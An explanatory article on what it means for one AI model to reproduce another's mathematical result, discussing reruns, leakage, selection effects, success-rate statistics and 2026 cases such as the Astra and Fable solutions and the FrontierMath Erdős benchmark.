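# Replication of AI-generated mathematics across models, and what their agreement shows

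## What it means to reproduce a mathematical result

In mathematics done with AI, a reproduction occurs when one model reaches a result that a different model has already reached, without having seen the first solution. What this agreement confirms depends on what was in doubt. Reproductions became common in 2026, when models began to solve problems that had been open for decades and people began to try other models on the same problems within hours or days. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, differ. The question had been open since the 1970s and is related to the better-known P versus NP problem. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

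### Problems, proofs and runs

An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered in the mathematical literature. Some have defeated generations of specialists, while others have received little attention. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, has seen AI solve both kinds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the solved problems were obscure and were solved with small changes to well-known techniques, while a few were famous and had been the subject of numerous papers. "Research-level" usually means that an answer would merit publication. To test AI models, Adamczewski and Bloom kept 68 problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

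A mathematical result can be a proof, a construction or a counterexample, together with its support. A proof is a chain of steps that ends in the claim, where each step follows from earlier steps or established facts. A construction gives an object with the required properties, such as a graph or an algorithm. A counterexample is an object that shows a general claim is false, as the number 2 does for the claim that all primes are odd. Some objects are hard to find but easy to check, so a short program can grade them. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement. For those problems, the grader has to assess the argument itself.

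A run is one attempt by one model at one problem. Two runs of the same model on the same problem can end differently, because a language model writes its answer one fragment at a time and normally picks each fragment at random from a weighted list of candidates. An early choice of method can change the rest of a proof attempt, which is many thousands of fragments long. A model's success rate is the share of runs, under stated conditions, in which it solves the problem.

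Those conditions include the harness, the program that gives the model the problem, tools and a budget, and collects its answer. In Adamczewski and Bloom's harness, the model gets a command line, a text editor, algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it has to finish within 72 hours and $300. A harness can change the outcome. In the second round of First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, a team from ETH Zurich put ChatGPT's answers before an "advisory council" of three chatbots and solved six problems out of ten. Nature reported that the team finished ahead of OpenAI's entry, which was ChatGPT with no harness. On a different set of conjectures, however, an elaborate agent with a library of papers did no better than a basic agent with minimal tools.

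Lean is a programming language in which people or models write proofs so that a computer can check every step. If a proof passes, readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it, but they still have to trust Lean and the wording of the theorem.

### Four activities that share a name

Writers on AI use "replicated" and "reproduced" for at least four different things.

The simplest kind of reproduction is a rerun, in which the same model gets the same problem again. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that, across repeated runs, three models could each solve a problem about hypergraphs "at least some of the time".

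Different people can also give the same model the same problem. In 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at M.I.T., and the University of California cryptographers Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai all used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on one question in quantum cryptography, and they submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Ragavan let the model run for two hours at a stretch, then checked its progress and redirected it where necessary, while Ananth and Sahai used a purpose-built system that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Because the model was the same but the people, prompts and harness differed, the episode helps show how much the success depended on one person's handling of the model.

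In a strict reproduction, a different model reaches the result unaided. After OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) appeared on 1 August, the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable the same ten problems, and it solved half of them within 24 hours. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Alpöge as saying that the model worked autonomously, from a generic prompt and without internet access. These precautions were meant to prevent leakage, which is any route by which a solution or hint reaches a model that is supposed to work without it.

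A check starts from an existing proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians then checked the argument and wrote a version that Alon, Bloom and colleagues describe as "human-verified" in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic staff tried to reproduce the result by giving the problem to isolated copies of their own model, which often took a different route.

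Not everyone separates checking a proof from reproducing a result. The mathematician Anthony Bordg, in an article summarised by Massive Science, likened checking a proof to replicating an experiment: if the checkers find an error, or cannot decide, the replication has failed. The analogy captures the social role of checking, but the two kinds of failure mean different things. A failed check has usually located a bad step, or at least one that nobody can follow. When a second model fails to reproduce a theorem, the first proof may still be sound and the second model too weak or unlucky. Success also differs, because a checker may miss a gap while following the original argument, a risk that a model working only from the problem does not face.

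### Why a proof is unlike an experiment

Scientists repeat experiments partly because a result may be due to chance. Miceli (2019) writes in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Research* that repetition is one of the ways scientists confirm a discovery. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes replication as obtaining consistent results on the same scientific question with different data. New data help show whether the first result was due to chance. Suppose that patients on a new drug recover faster than patients without it. The drug may be effective, or healthier patients may have ended up in the treated group by chance, and a second trial with new patients helps to tell these apart. If nineteen further trials found no effect, most people would attribute the first result to luck.

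If a model fails to prove a theorem in nineteen runs and writes a valid proof in the twentieth, the failures are evidence about the model, but they don't make the proof any less valid, because a proof contains no data that could have come out differently. Its validity depends only on whether every step follows, even if the model found it by luck.

An example from 1966 makes this concrete. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler had conjectured that, for *n* greater than 2, it takes at least *n* *n*th powers to add up to another *n*th power, so that a fifth power would need at least five others. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, a paper of two sentences, reported that a search on a CDC 6600 computer had found one with four:

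27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check by arithmetic that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The powers on the left are 14,348,907; 4,182,119,424; 16,105,100,000; and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is also 144⁵. This proves Euler's sum of powers conjecture false, regardless of how the numbers were found.

Brian Hayes's *Four Fifths = A Fifth* (2014) describes how he came across the equation in a 1970 article that had 85 in place of 84. Arithmetic was enough to expose the mistake. With 85, three of the four numbers being added are odd, so their sum is odd, while 144⁵ is even. A computer calculation showed that the two sides differed by 254,933,701. Hayes also repeated the search with a few lines of code, which found the correct equation in about 30 seconds, but finding it again did not make it any more true.

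Lander and Parkin also claimed that their equation was the *smallest* instance. Arithmetic on the five numbers cannot confirm this, because the claim depends on the computer having correctly checked every smaller candidate. A second search, written separately, would be evidence for it. Hayes's program does not provide that evidence, because it stops at the first solution it finds and so never tries a combination whose smallest number is above 27.

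### Why people reproduce results anyway

Most research proofs are more like the claim about the smallest instance than the equation, because a reader cannot confirm them at a glance. They run to many pages of ordinary prose and formulas, skip steps that experts can supply, and rely on earlier papers. Mathematicians therefore take a good deal on trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on.

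This trust is sometimes misplaced. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 reviews by one unusually careful reviewer of mathematical papers and judged that 17 of them reported serious errors. The sample is small and perhaps unusual, but a third is a high rate of serious error for papers whose authors believed them to be correct.

AI has made it harder to judge a proof by reading it. Weak mathematicians tend to write badly, which used to warn readers that a proof might be wrong, but the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that "AI has broken that signal" (*Proof by intimidation*). AI companies can also misjudge their own models' proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten problems in the first round of First Proof and said its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside experts examined it (*First Proof submissions*,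 2026).

The volume of AI-generated results also makes them hard to check. OpenAI released 372 results in one day that October. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly any human had yet understood any of the proofs, and that only some of them came with a version in Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, found the paper on it impossible to read without help from an AI. Proper refereeing is slow and takes many experts. For First Proof's second round, the organisers needed thirty experts to judge 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and they would have to repeat the effort for every new system.

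Running a second model costs much less than having someone spend a month checking the first proof. OpenAI said the computing for all ten of its August solutions cost roughly $2,000, excluding failed attempts at other problems. If a different model arrives at the same theorem by itself, readers who can't spend that month have some evidence about whether to believe the first proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how independent the two attempts were and how often the two models make the same mistakes.

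People also reproduce results to find out what a model can do. When Alpöge posted the Fable results, one reader asked why Alpöge had not picked unsolved problems: "What is the point of this exercise?" The answer in thezvi was that it calibrates estimates of a model's capabilities. Fable's success showed that it was better at mathematics than people had supposed, but did not make OpenAI's model any worse.

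Announcements alone are a poor guide to capability. Tao has complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often omit the cost and the amount of human help. It is also often unclear how much of a solution had already been published. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat these complaints, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and add that nobody compares models systematically on the same problems. They gave five AI models equal budgets and one attempt at each of their 68 Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean, so the scores may understate what they can do in ordinary prose. Still, the announced successes would not have suggested that four of the five models would solve nothing.

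### Four questions with different answers

Someone who asks whether a result has been reproduced may want to know whether the theorem is true, whether the given proof is valid, whether the model would succeed again, or whether the work was original. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

A theorem can be true even when a particular proof of it is invalid. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers. A reviewer found a significant flaw, and Wiles needed another year to get around it, according to Live Science. The theorem was true throughout, but the 1993 argument did not prove it. If someone else had proved the theorem by another method that summer, their proof would have established that the theorem was true without fixing the flaw in Wiles's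 argument. Similarly, reproducing a result can raise confidence in the theorem, but finding out whether the first proof is valid requires checking that proof.

A model's success rate measures how likely it is to repeat a success under given conditions. The rate does not show whether a particular proof is correct, since a model may produce a flawless proof only once in a thousand attempts, or the same faulty argument nearly every time. Reruns measure the rate directly, and runs by other people also show whether it holds when the prompt and harness change.

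A result is original only if nobody has already published it, and none of the four activities routinely includes a search for earlier publications. Ananth and Sahai nearly missed one while working on how to encrypt a message so that nobody can split the ciphertext into two usable copies. Shortly before posting the paper, Ananth remembered having seen the model's first construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year. The remaining new contribution was the proof that the scheme gave the stronger security that researchers wanted.

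Easy reproduction can even count against originality, because several models may all reliably find a solution that was in the papers they trained on. A wide range of work recombines known techniques, which falls between copying a published solution and inventing a method. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that such work can be legitimate research, and experts may need time to judge how original it is. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture falls somewhere in this range. Alon and colleagues trace its crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to several earlier mathematicians, yet the conjecture had stood since 1946.

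## Whether a success was a fluke

A reported success can be a fluke in three ways. In a *lucky run*, a model solves a problem it nearly always fails at. In a *lucky pick*, someone tries a model on many problems and announces only the ones it solved, which makes the model look more capable than it is. In a *convincing error*, the model's proof looks right but is wrong.

Lucky runs and lucky picks can mislead people about the model, but they do not affect whether the mathematics is correct. Reruns expose a lucky run because they measure the model's success rate on that problem. They also help with lucky picks. Suppose that two companies each try a model on 1,000 problems and announce ten solutions. Model A has a 1% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves the same ten problems and no others. The announcements look alike, but if the companies rerun the ten announced problems,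 A will probably solve none of them and B will solve them all. The reruns do not reveal the 990 failures, which readers can learn about only if the companies publish the list of problems they tried.

A reproduction by a different model is less direct evidence about the original model than a repeat by the original model itself. But if other models of similar ability solve the problem within a few runs, the original success was probably not a one-in-a-thousand accident.

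Neither rerunning a model nor trying a different one reliably catches a convincing error, because a model that makes a tempting mistake once may make it again, and so may another model. The Sociable reports that in early tests by First Proof, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review.

### A problem about hypergraphs

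One success that other models soon repeated was on a conjecture from a 2019 paper by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson. They could not settle it then or in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models.

A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. The aim is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible such that, for any selection of its groups, at most *n* points lie in exactly one selected group. Every point must belong to at least one group, because otherwise one could add unlimited points without raising this count.

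A small example has three points, *a*, *b* and *c*, and two groups, {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}. Either group alone gives a count of two. The two groups together also give a count of two, because *b* lies in both and is not counted. A limit of two therefore allows at least three points. The general question belongs to Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure can grow before some pattern becomes unavoidable.

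Brian and Larson already had a construction for every *n*. The number of points it gives for *n* is half of *n*, rounded down, plus the numbers for the two halves of *n* (for an odd *n*, the whole numbers on either side of the half). This gives 1, 3, 5 and 8 points for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 7 + 16 + 20 = 43 points for *n* = 15. AI models had to write a program that beats these numbers by a constant factor, according to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. The program didn't have to beat them for small *n*, but it did at *n* = 15, where it needed at least 44 points.

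In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Geby Jaff obtained one shortly afterwards. Brian confirmed Barreto and Price's solution. He had wondered whether the same approach might be possible, but "it seemed hard to work out". The new construction removes an inefficiency in the old one, and Brian described the resulting match between the lower and upper bounds as quite good for a Ramsey theory problem.

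Epoch AI then finished a general harness for its open problems and ran other models on this one, four times each. GPT-5.4 is a close relative of the model that Barreto and Price used, so its runs were nearly reruns. Gemini and Opus come from other companies, Google and Anthropic, so their runs were attempts at reproduction. Epoch also tried three older models to find out which model was the first that could solve the problem.

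| Model | Runs that solved the problem | Success rates compatible with this (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |

These runs established less than Brian had confirmed. A grading program can test a model's script only at particular values of *n*, but the mathematical claim covers every value. Epoch did not check whether the models could then write a self-contained proof of the general result. In the table, "solved" means a script passed the grading program.

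In July Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark because it fell short of the minimum notability, and said that the removal had nothing to do with the content of the AI's solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the lowest tier as problems that are at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on. As of July the harness also gave models a web search tool, which could expose them to a solution once it is public.

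### What four runs can rule out

The intervals in the table are wide because four runs are compatible with very different success rates. An exact 95% interval leaves out a rate *p* if that rate would make the observed number of successes surprisingly high or surprisingly low, where "surprisingly" means a probability below 2.5%. A model with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the runs are independent, so its chance of at least one success is

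1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Opus 4.6 succeeded in one of four runs. The lower end of the interval is about 0.6%, the success rate *p* at which the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, equals 0.025. The upper end is about 81%, the rate at which the chance of at most one success, (1 − *p*)⁴ + 4*p*(1 − *p*)³, equals 0.025.

So Opus 4.6 may solve the problem four times in five, or only once in more than a hundred runs. The data do rule out a success rate as low as one in a thousand, which would give a model only a 0.4% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs. The three newer models together give stronger evidence. If each had a success rate of 1%, the chance that all three would succeed at least once in four runs would be about one in 16,000. The problem was therefore well within reach of several models by March 2026, and it would be odd if GPT-5.4 Pro had needed exceptional luck. Its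 success rate remains unknown because nobody has published how many attempts came before Barreto and Price's success.

Four runs are too few to rank Gemini 3.1 Pro above Opus 4.6, since the difference is a single run. Four failures also don't show that a model is incapable of solving a problem, because a model that solves it a quarter of the time has a 32% chance of failing four times in a row. Ruling out a success rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

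When the runs are pooled by generation, the newer models succeeded in five of twelve and the older ones in none of twelve. If all 24 runs had been equally likely to succeed, the probability of all five successes coming from the newer models would be 1.9%. This is reasonable evidence that the newer models, as a group, were better at this problem, but it doesn't show that any particular newer model was better than any particular older one.

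The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it goes badly wrong with an average over many. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that over 32 runs of GPT-5, a 2025 model, the share of hard mathematics problems solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. If every problem had had a success rate of even 10%, 32 runs would have solved about 97% of them, so many must have had rates close to zero, where more runs hardly help. Other problems had intermediate rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 harder problems each solved six but solved eight between them, so only four problems were solved both times. The two identical scores alone would have made the model look more consistent than it was.

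### The computing budget

A success rate also depends on how much computing the model may use while it works. OpenAI measured this on the unit-distance problem. During an evaluation on a collection of Erdős problems, its model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about pairs of points exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). After verifying the proof, the company ran its models on the problem again with varying computing budgets.

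Even with the largest budget, the model solved the problem only half of the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. That is still a high rate for a problem that had been unsolved for eighty years, and it rules out a lucky run at that budget. Four independent runs would have a 94% chance of producing at least one solution, but someone who tried once and failed would learn little about whether the model could solve the problem.

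A less capable model can sometimes get the same result with help. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint. This suggests GPT-5.5 was close to the solution, but a success with a hint cannot count towards its unaided success rate.

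Anthropic's reproduction with Claude Mythos shows how a harness can hide the success rate of a single run. The Decoder describes a system in which isolated copies of the model develop approaches, one copy summarises them, and further copies work independently from the summary. If each run had a 5% chance of solving the problem, a harness that could recognise a correct solution would succeed 92% of the time with fifty independent runs. Sharing a summary makes the copies less independent, so this calculation is not exact for the system described. The system's success is weak evidence of how often one copy would succeed alone.

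Mythos sometimes found OpenAI's solution as well as its own. The mathematician Daniel Litt nonetheless called Anthropic's result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. A one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later ran Fable on the Astra problems, also proves less than OpenAI's theorem. OpenAI's model showed that the number of unit distances among *n* points can reach *n* to the power 1 + *δ* for a fixed positive *δ*. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* explains that Alpöge's argument gives up this fixed gain to use simpler tools. The argument still refutes the bound Erdős proposed in 1946. Anyone recording successes has to state which of these theorems counted as a solution.

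### Fable and the ten Astra problems

The ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August came from an internal version of Astra, the model family it later released as GPT-6. All ten problems had been open for at least a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). OpenAI described the ten as "a selection". Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had also tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each.

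Alpöge was well placed to try the same problems on a rival model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge, who works at both Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and that several independent mathematicians had since verified the counterexample. For the Astra problems, Alpöge used a setup like the one behind an earlier announcement on the unit-distance problem, and described "paranoia" about leaks.

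Within 24 hours Fable had solved problems four to eight on OpenAI's list:

- Connes's rigidity conjecture, posed in 1980, held that for certain groups (the mathematical descriptions of sets of symmetries) a related algebraic object works like a fingerprint that identifies the group. It is false.
- The problem on arithmetic circuits asked for better lower bounds on the number of operations needed to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix.
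- The quantum parallel repetition problem asked whether the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies.
- The closest vector problem concerns how hard it is to find even an approximately nearest point in a regular grid, and it bears on some newer forms of cryptography.
- Ehrhart's volume conjecture gives the greatest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.

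Alpöge thought that only on Ehrhart's conjecture had the two models found basically the same argument.

Alpöge announced the five solutions before posting the proofs, saying the files would follow once they were on the company's site. At that point the evidence for the solutions was Alpöge's word, whereas OpenAI had already published Lean proofs of its own. The announcement gave the elapsed time but not the number of runs or the cost. It therefore showed that Fable could solve these problems with a day's work, but gave no success rate to compare with Astra's.

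Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for Astra's proof on quantum games, had tried an older model, GPT-5.5, on the same question a month earlier, and it had not made much progress. Fable's success on the question makes it plausible that the model generations differ, but one person's informal attempt can't establish this, for the same reason that four failed runs can't.

### The argument over a control group

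Alpöge's announcement started an argument about how much better Astra was than models people could already use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, complained that OpenAI had published "a numerator without a denominator", because it had not said which problems Astra failed to solve. He suspected that OpenAI's main advance might have been finding which open problems suited a certain kind of search, and that many systems could solve such problems once someone had identified them, in which case Astra itself might be only a small improvement. He also wrote on X that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group", meaning it had not given the same problems to an existing model.

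The mathematician Elliot Glazer similarly suspected that Astra was not a step change beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and that the ten results reflected a concerted effort to get results out of Astra. Glazer thought Sol could have achieved some of them too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, replied that the comparison left out part of the achievement, and drew an analogy to finding security flaws in software. Claude Mythos could find flaws in a large program without knowing where to look, while weaker models often found the same flaw once someone showed them the right code. Similarly, OpenAI had given Astra a range of major open problems and learned which ones it could solve, while Alpöge started from the list of successes.

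Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with Marcus that OpenAI should have had a control group, and thought it should at least have tried Sol with a similar budget. Later evidence supported part of Glazer's suspicion. Sol and Fable both proved the existence of non-sofic groups, another of the ten results, in their ordinary chat interfaces.

Fable could solve only five of the ten problems even if it were as good as Astra. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of solving any one of twenty problems in a single run. Astra tries all twenty and solves about ten, and OpenAI announces those. Fable then tries the ten announced problems and solves about five. Astra appears to lead by ten to five because the list includes only problems that Astra solved. One of Mowshowitz's readers similarly suggested that there might be a different list of ten problems that Fable can solve, of which Astra would solve only half.

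The five solutions are equally compatible with Astra really being better, since Fable might solve the same five problems every time and have no chance at the others. Rerunning Astra on its own ten problems would help distinguish these possibilities by showing how much of its perfect score came from selection. A better test would give both models problems that neither had tried.

Marcus's suggestion that people, rather than Astra, made the crucial choice is harder to assess. OpenAI's staff supplied the problems, but they could not have known which ones the model would solve until they ran it and discarded its failures. The roughly $2,000 that OpenAI quoted leaves out those failures, which were part of the cost of getting the ten successes. Alpöge avoided that part of the cost by starting from OpenAI's list.

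### Fixing the problems in advance

FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom published a month later, came close to making the missing comparison. Bloom chose its 68 problems from 652 open ones before any of the models tried them, so no model's successes could influence the list. All five models (Astra, Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Fable) tried every problem once under the same $300 limit, and the scores include every failure.

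OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged the model at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's unsuccessful attempts had actually cost between $545 and $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that had stayed under the $300 limit at the true price. This removed Astra's disproof of the first problem on Bloom's website, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem." The disproof had cost $405, and without a limit fixed beforehand it would have been tempting to count it.

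That left Astra with two solutions out of 68, which cost $218 and $247, and the other models with none. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that Astra was better. The exact confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10% for two successes in 68, and up to 5% for none. If Astra and Sol were equally likely to solve any problem and solved two between them, both solutions would be Astra's about a quarter of the time.

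The reruns are more informative. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different setup. The table gives the totals for the five problems that Astra solved at least once.

| Problem on Bloom's website | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
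| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 are the two that counted towards the score. Astra solved them again in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300, so luck is a poor explanation. The other four models had each failed at both problems with the same $300, so Astra had an advantage on these two problems at least. That advantage was in producing a complete Lean proof, though, and translation into Lean can be the larger part of that work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's unit-distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

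Problems 548 and 571 look more like lucky runs, although one success in three attempts is compatible with success rates from about 1% to 91%. Epoch completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the problems that Astra never solved, 172 attempts in all. An average success rate of 2% across those attempts would have produced at least one solution 97% of the time, so the average was probably lower. Some problems could still have had much higher success rates, since three attempts at a problem with a 20% success rate would all fail about half the time.

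The benchmark run for Astra cost roughly $20,000. The full set of attempts, including failures, cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

The scores were also soon out of date. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of those solutions came in a single release by OpenAI. The August results from five models, at $300 a problem, did not predict what a company could do two months later with its own model and methods.

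### A denominator of about 4,000

In that release, in early October, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which Marcus had asked for in August. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model. That is a success rate of 9%, but the rate depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the problems it tried.

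Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates come from different lists of problems, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model got worse. OpenAI's rate also mixes different conditions. Most results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, but the company said that its most striking one, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders cannot rerun the rest under the same conditions.

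Attempting more problems also creates more chances for a convincing but wrong proof to pass screening. Suppose the model fails at 3,600 problems, and one failure in a hundred produces a wrong proof that passes the company's screening. The release would then contain 36 wrong proofs. Publishing the number of problems attempted helps readers see this risk but does not identify the wrong proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

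First Proof's third test, held the same month, addressed both selection and convincing errors. The organisers gave five systems the same ten research problems, allowed each 24 hours with no human input, and had thirty experts grade the anonymised answers. They deducted points for wrong answers, so a system scored better by leaving a problem blank than by getting it wrong. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven problems correctly for $36, while a harness built around it, called ProofCouncil, answered nine for $1,888. With only ten problems, a gap of two could easily be chance. The system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer it submitted contained major errors.

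## What makes two solutions independent

People often call two solutions independent when they mean only that the solvers did not communicate. That rules out copying, but a reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true also needs some assurance that the solvers were not prone to the same mistake.

Two efforts are *isolated* if no information about the problem or its solution passes between them. They have *independent errors* if a mistake in one does not make the same mistake more likely in the other. A *common cause* is anything that makes both more likely to contain the same mistake.

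Solutions produced in isolation can still contain the same mistake. Suppose two people who have never met look up Lander and Parkin's equation in the 1970 article with the misprint. Both will write 85 in place of 84, so they will agree and be wrong. Similarly, two runs of one model on separate computers exchange no information, but both start with whatever misconceptions the model acquired in training.

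Two efforts can also have independent errors without being isolated from each other. A mathematician who hears only that someone has solved a problem is no longer working in isolation, but the news contains no step of the proof, so there is no faulty step to copy. Isolation matters most for judging what a model can do unaided and who deserves credit, while independent errors matter most for judging whether the theorem is true.

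### Routes of leakage

If a proof is on the web when a company collects its training text, the model may later repeat it from memory and appear to have discovered it. The best protection is to use a model whose training ended before the solution appeared. Claude Fable, for example, was in use before OpenAI published its ten Astra proofs, so unless Anthropic retrained it in the meantime, its training text cannot have included them.

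The relevant date is when the solution first existed in a form the company could collect, which may be well before publication. Mathematicians circulate drafts, give talks and discuss unfinished work with chatbots. A solution may also be much older than anyone realises. Seven months before OpenAI announced its unit-distance result, company executive Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. Two models could easily have agreed on all ten by finding the same published solutions. A training date cannot rule this out, so someone has to search the literature.

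Web access is easier to control. Testers can cut the model off from the internet or, as Adamczewski and Bloom did, give it an offline library, provided the library predates the solution. A log of every page the model opens lets other people check what it read.

Hints in the prompt are harder to spot. A request to "find a counterexample" reveals that the conjecture is false, and naming a technique may remove most of the search. One small hint was enough for GPT-5.5 to disprove the unit-distance conjecture. The organisers can avoid such hints by using one generic prompt for every problem, or by asking someone who has not seen the solution to write the prompt. They also need to publish the prompt in full, which companies rarely do. OpenAI released 372 results in October, but only ten came with prompts, and only those ten included any record of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues point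 out that these records, which OpenAI calls "reasoning traces", are compressed summaries.

The choice of problem can also be a hint, as when Alpöge gave Fable only problems that Astra had already solved. The wording can be one too, because an open question often has several versions, and a tester who has seen the solution may pick the version that turned out to be manageable. Fixing the list of problems and their wording before either model starts prevents both kinds of hint. If one model has already succeeded, the organisers can mix its problem with similar unsolved ones and have someone who does not know which is which supervise the runs.

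The last way one solution can influence another is through the news that it exists. The software developer Simon Willison suggested that such news alone "might trigger millions of dollars in LLM spending to get there first". News of whether the conjecture was proved or disproved helps even more, since a model told that a conjecture is false can stop looking for a proof. Such news can also spread an error, because if the first announcement is wrong, a second model told to prove the same false claim may well write a convincing proof of it.

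The organisers can limit a rumour's influence by asking some runs to prove the claim and others to disprove it, with equal budgets. They can rule it out completely only by using runs that finished before the news got out and have timestamps that outsiders can trust.

### Two teams and one model

The two papers on unclonable encryption from July 2026 show how closely isolated efforts can coincide. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Seyoon Ragavan and Amit Sahai heard the same open question in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan, working alone, and Sahai, working with Prabhanjan Ananth, then each gave the question to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The overlap came to light when Ragavan sent a finished proof to a friend, one of Ananth's doctoral students, who heard about the other proof in a meeting with Ananth that same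 day.

In the simplest form of unclonable encryption, Alice encrypts a single bit as a quantum state. An attacker without the key turns this state into two parts and gives one to Bob and the other to Charlie. Bob and Charlie then both learn the key but cannot communicate, and they win if both name the bit correctly. They can win half of the time by agreeing on a random guess beforehand. A secure scheme keeps their chance of winning extremely close to one half.

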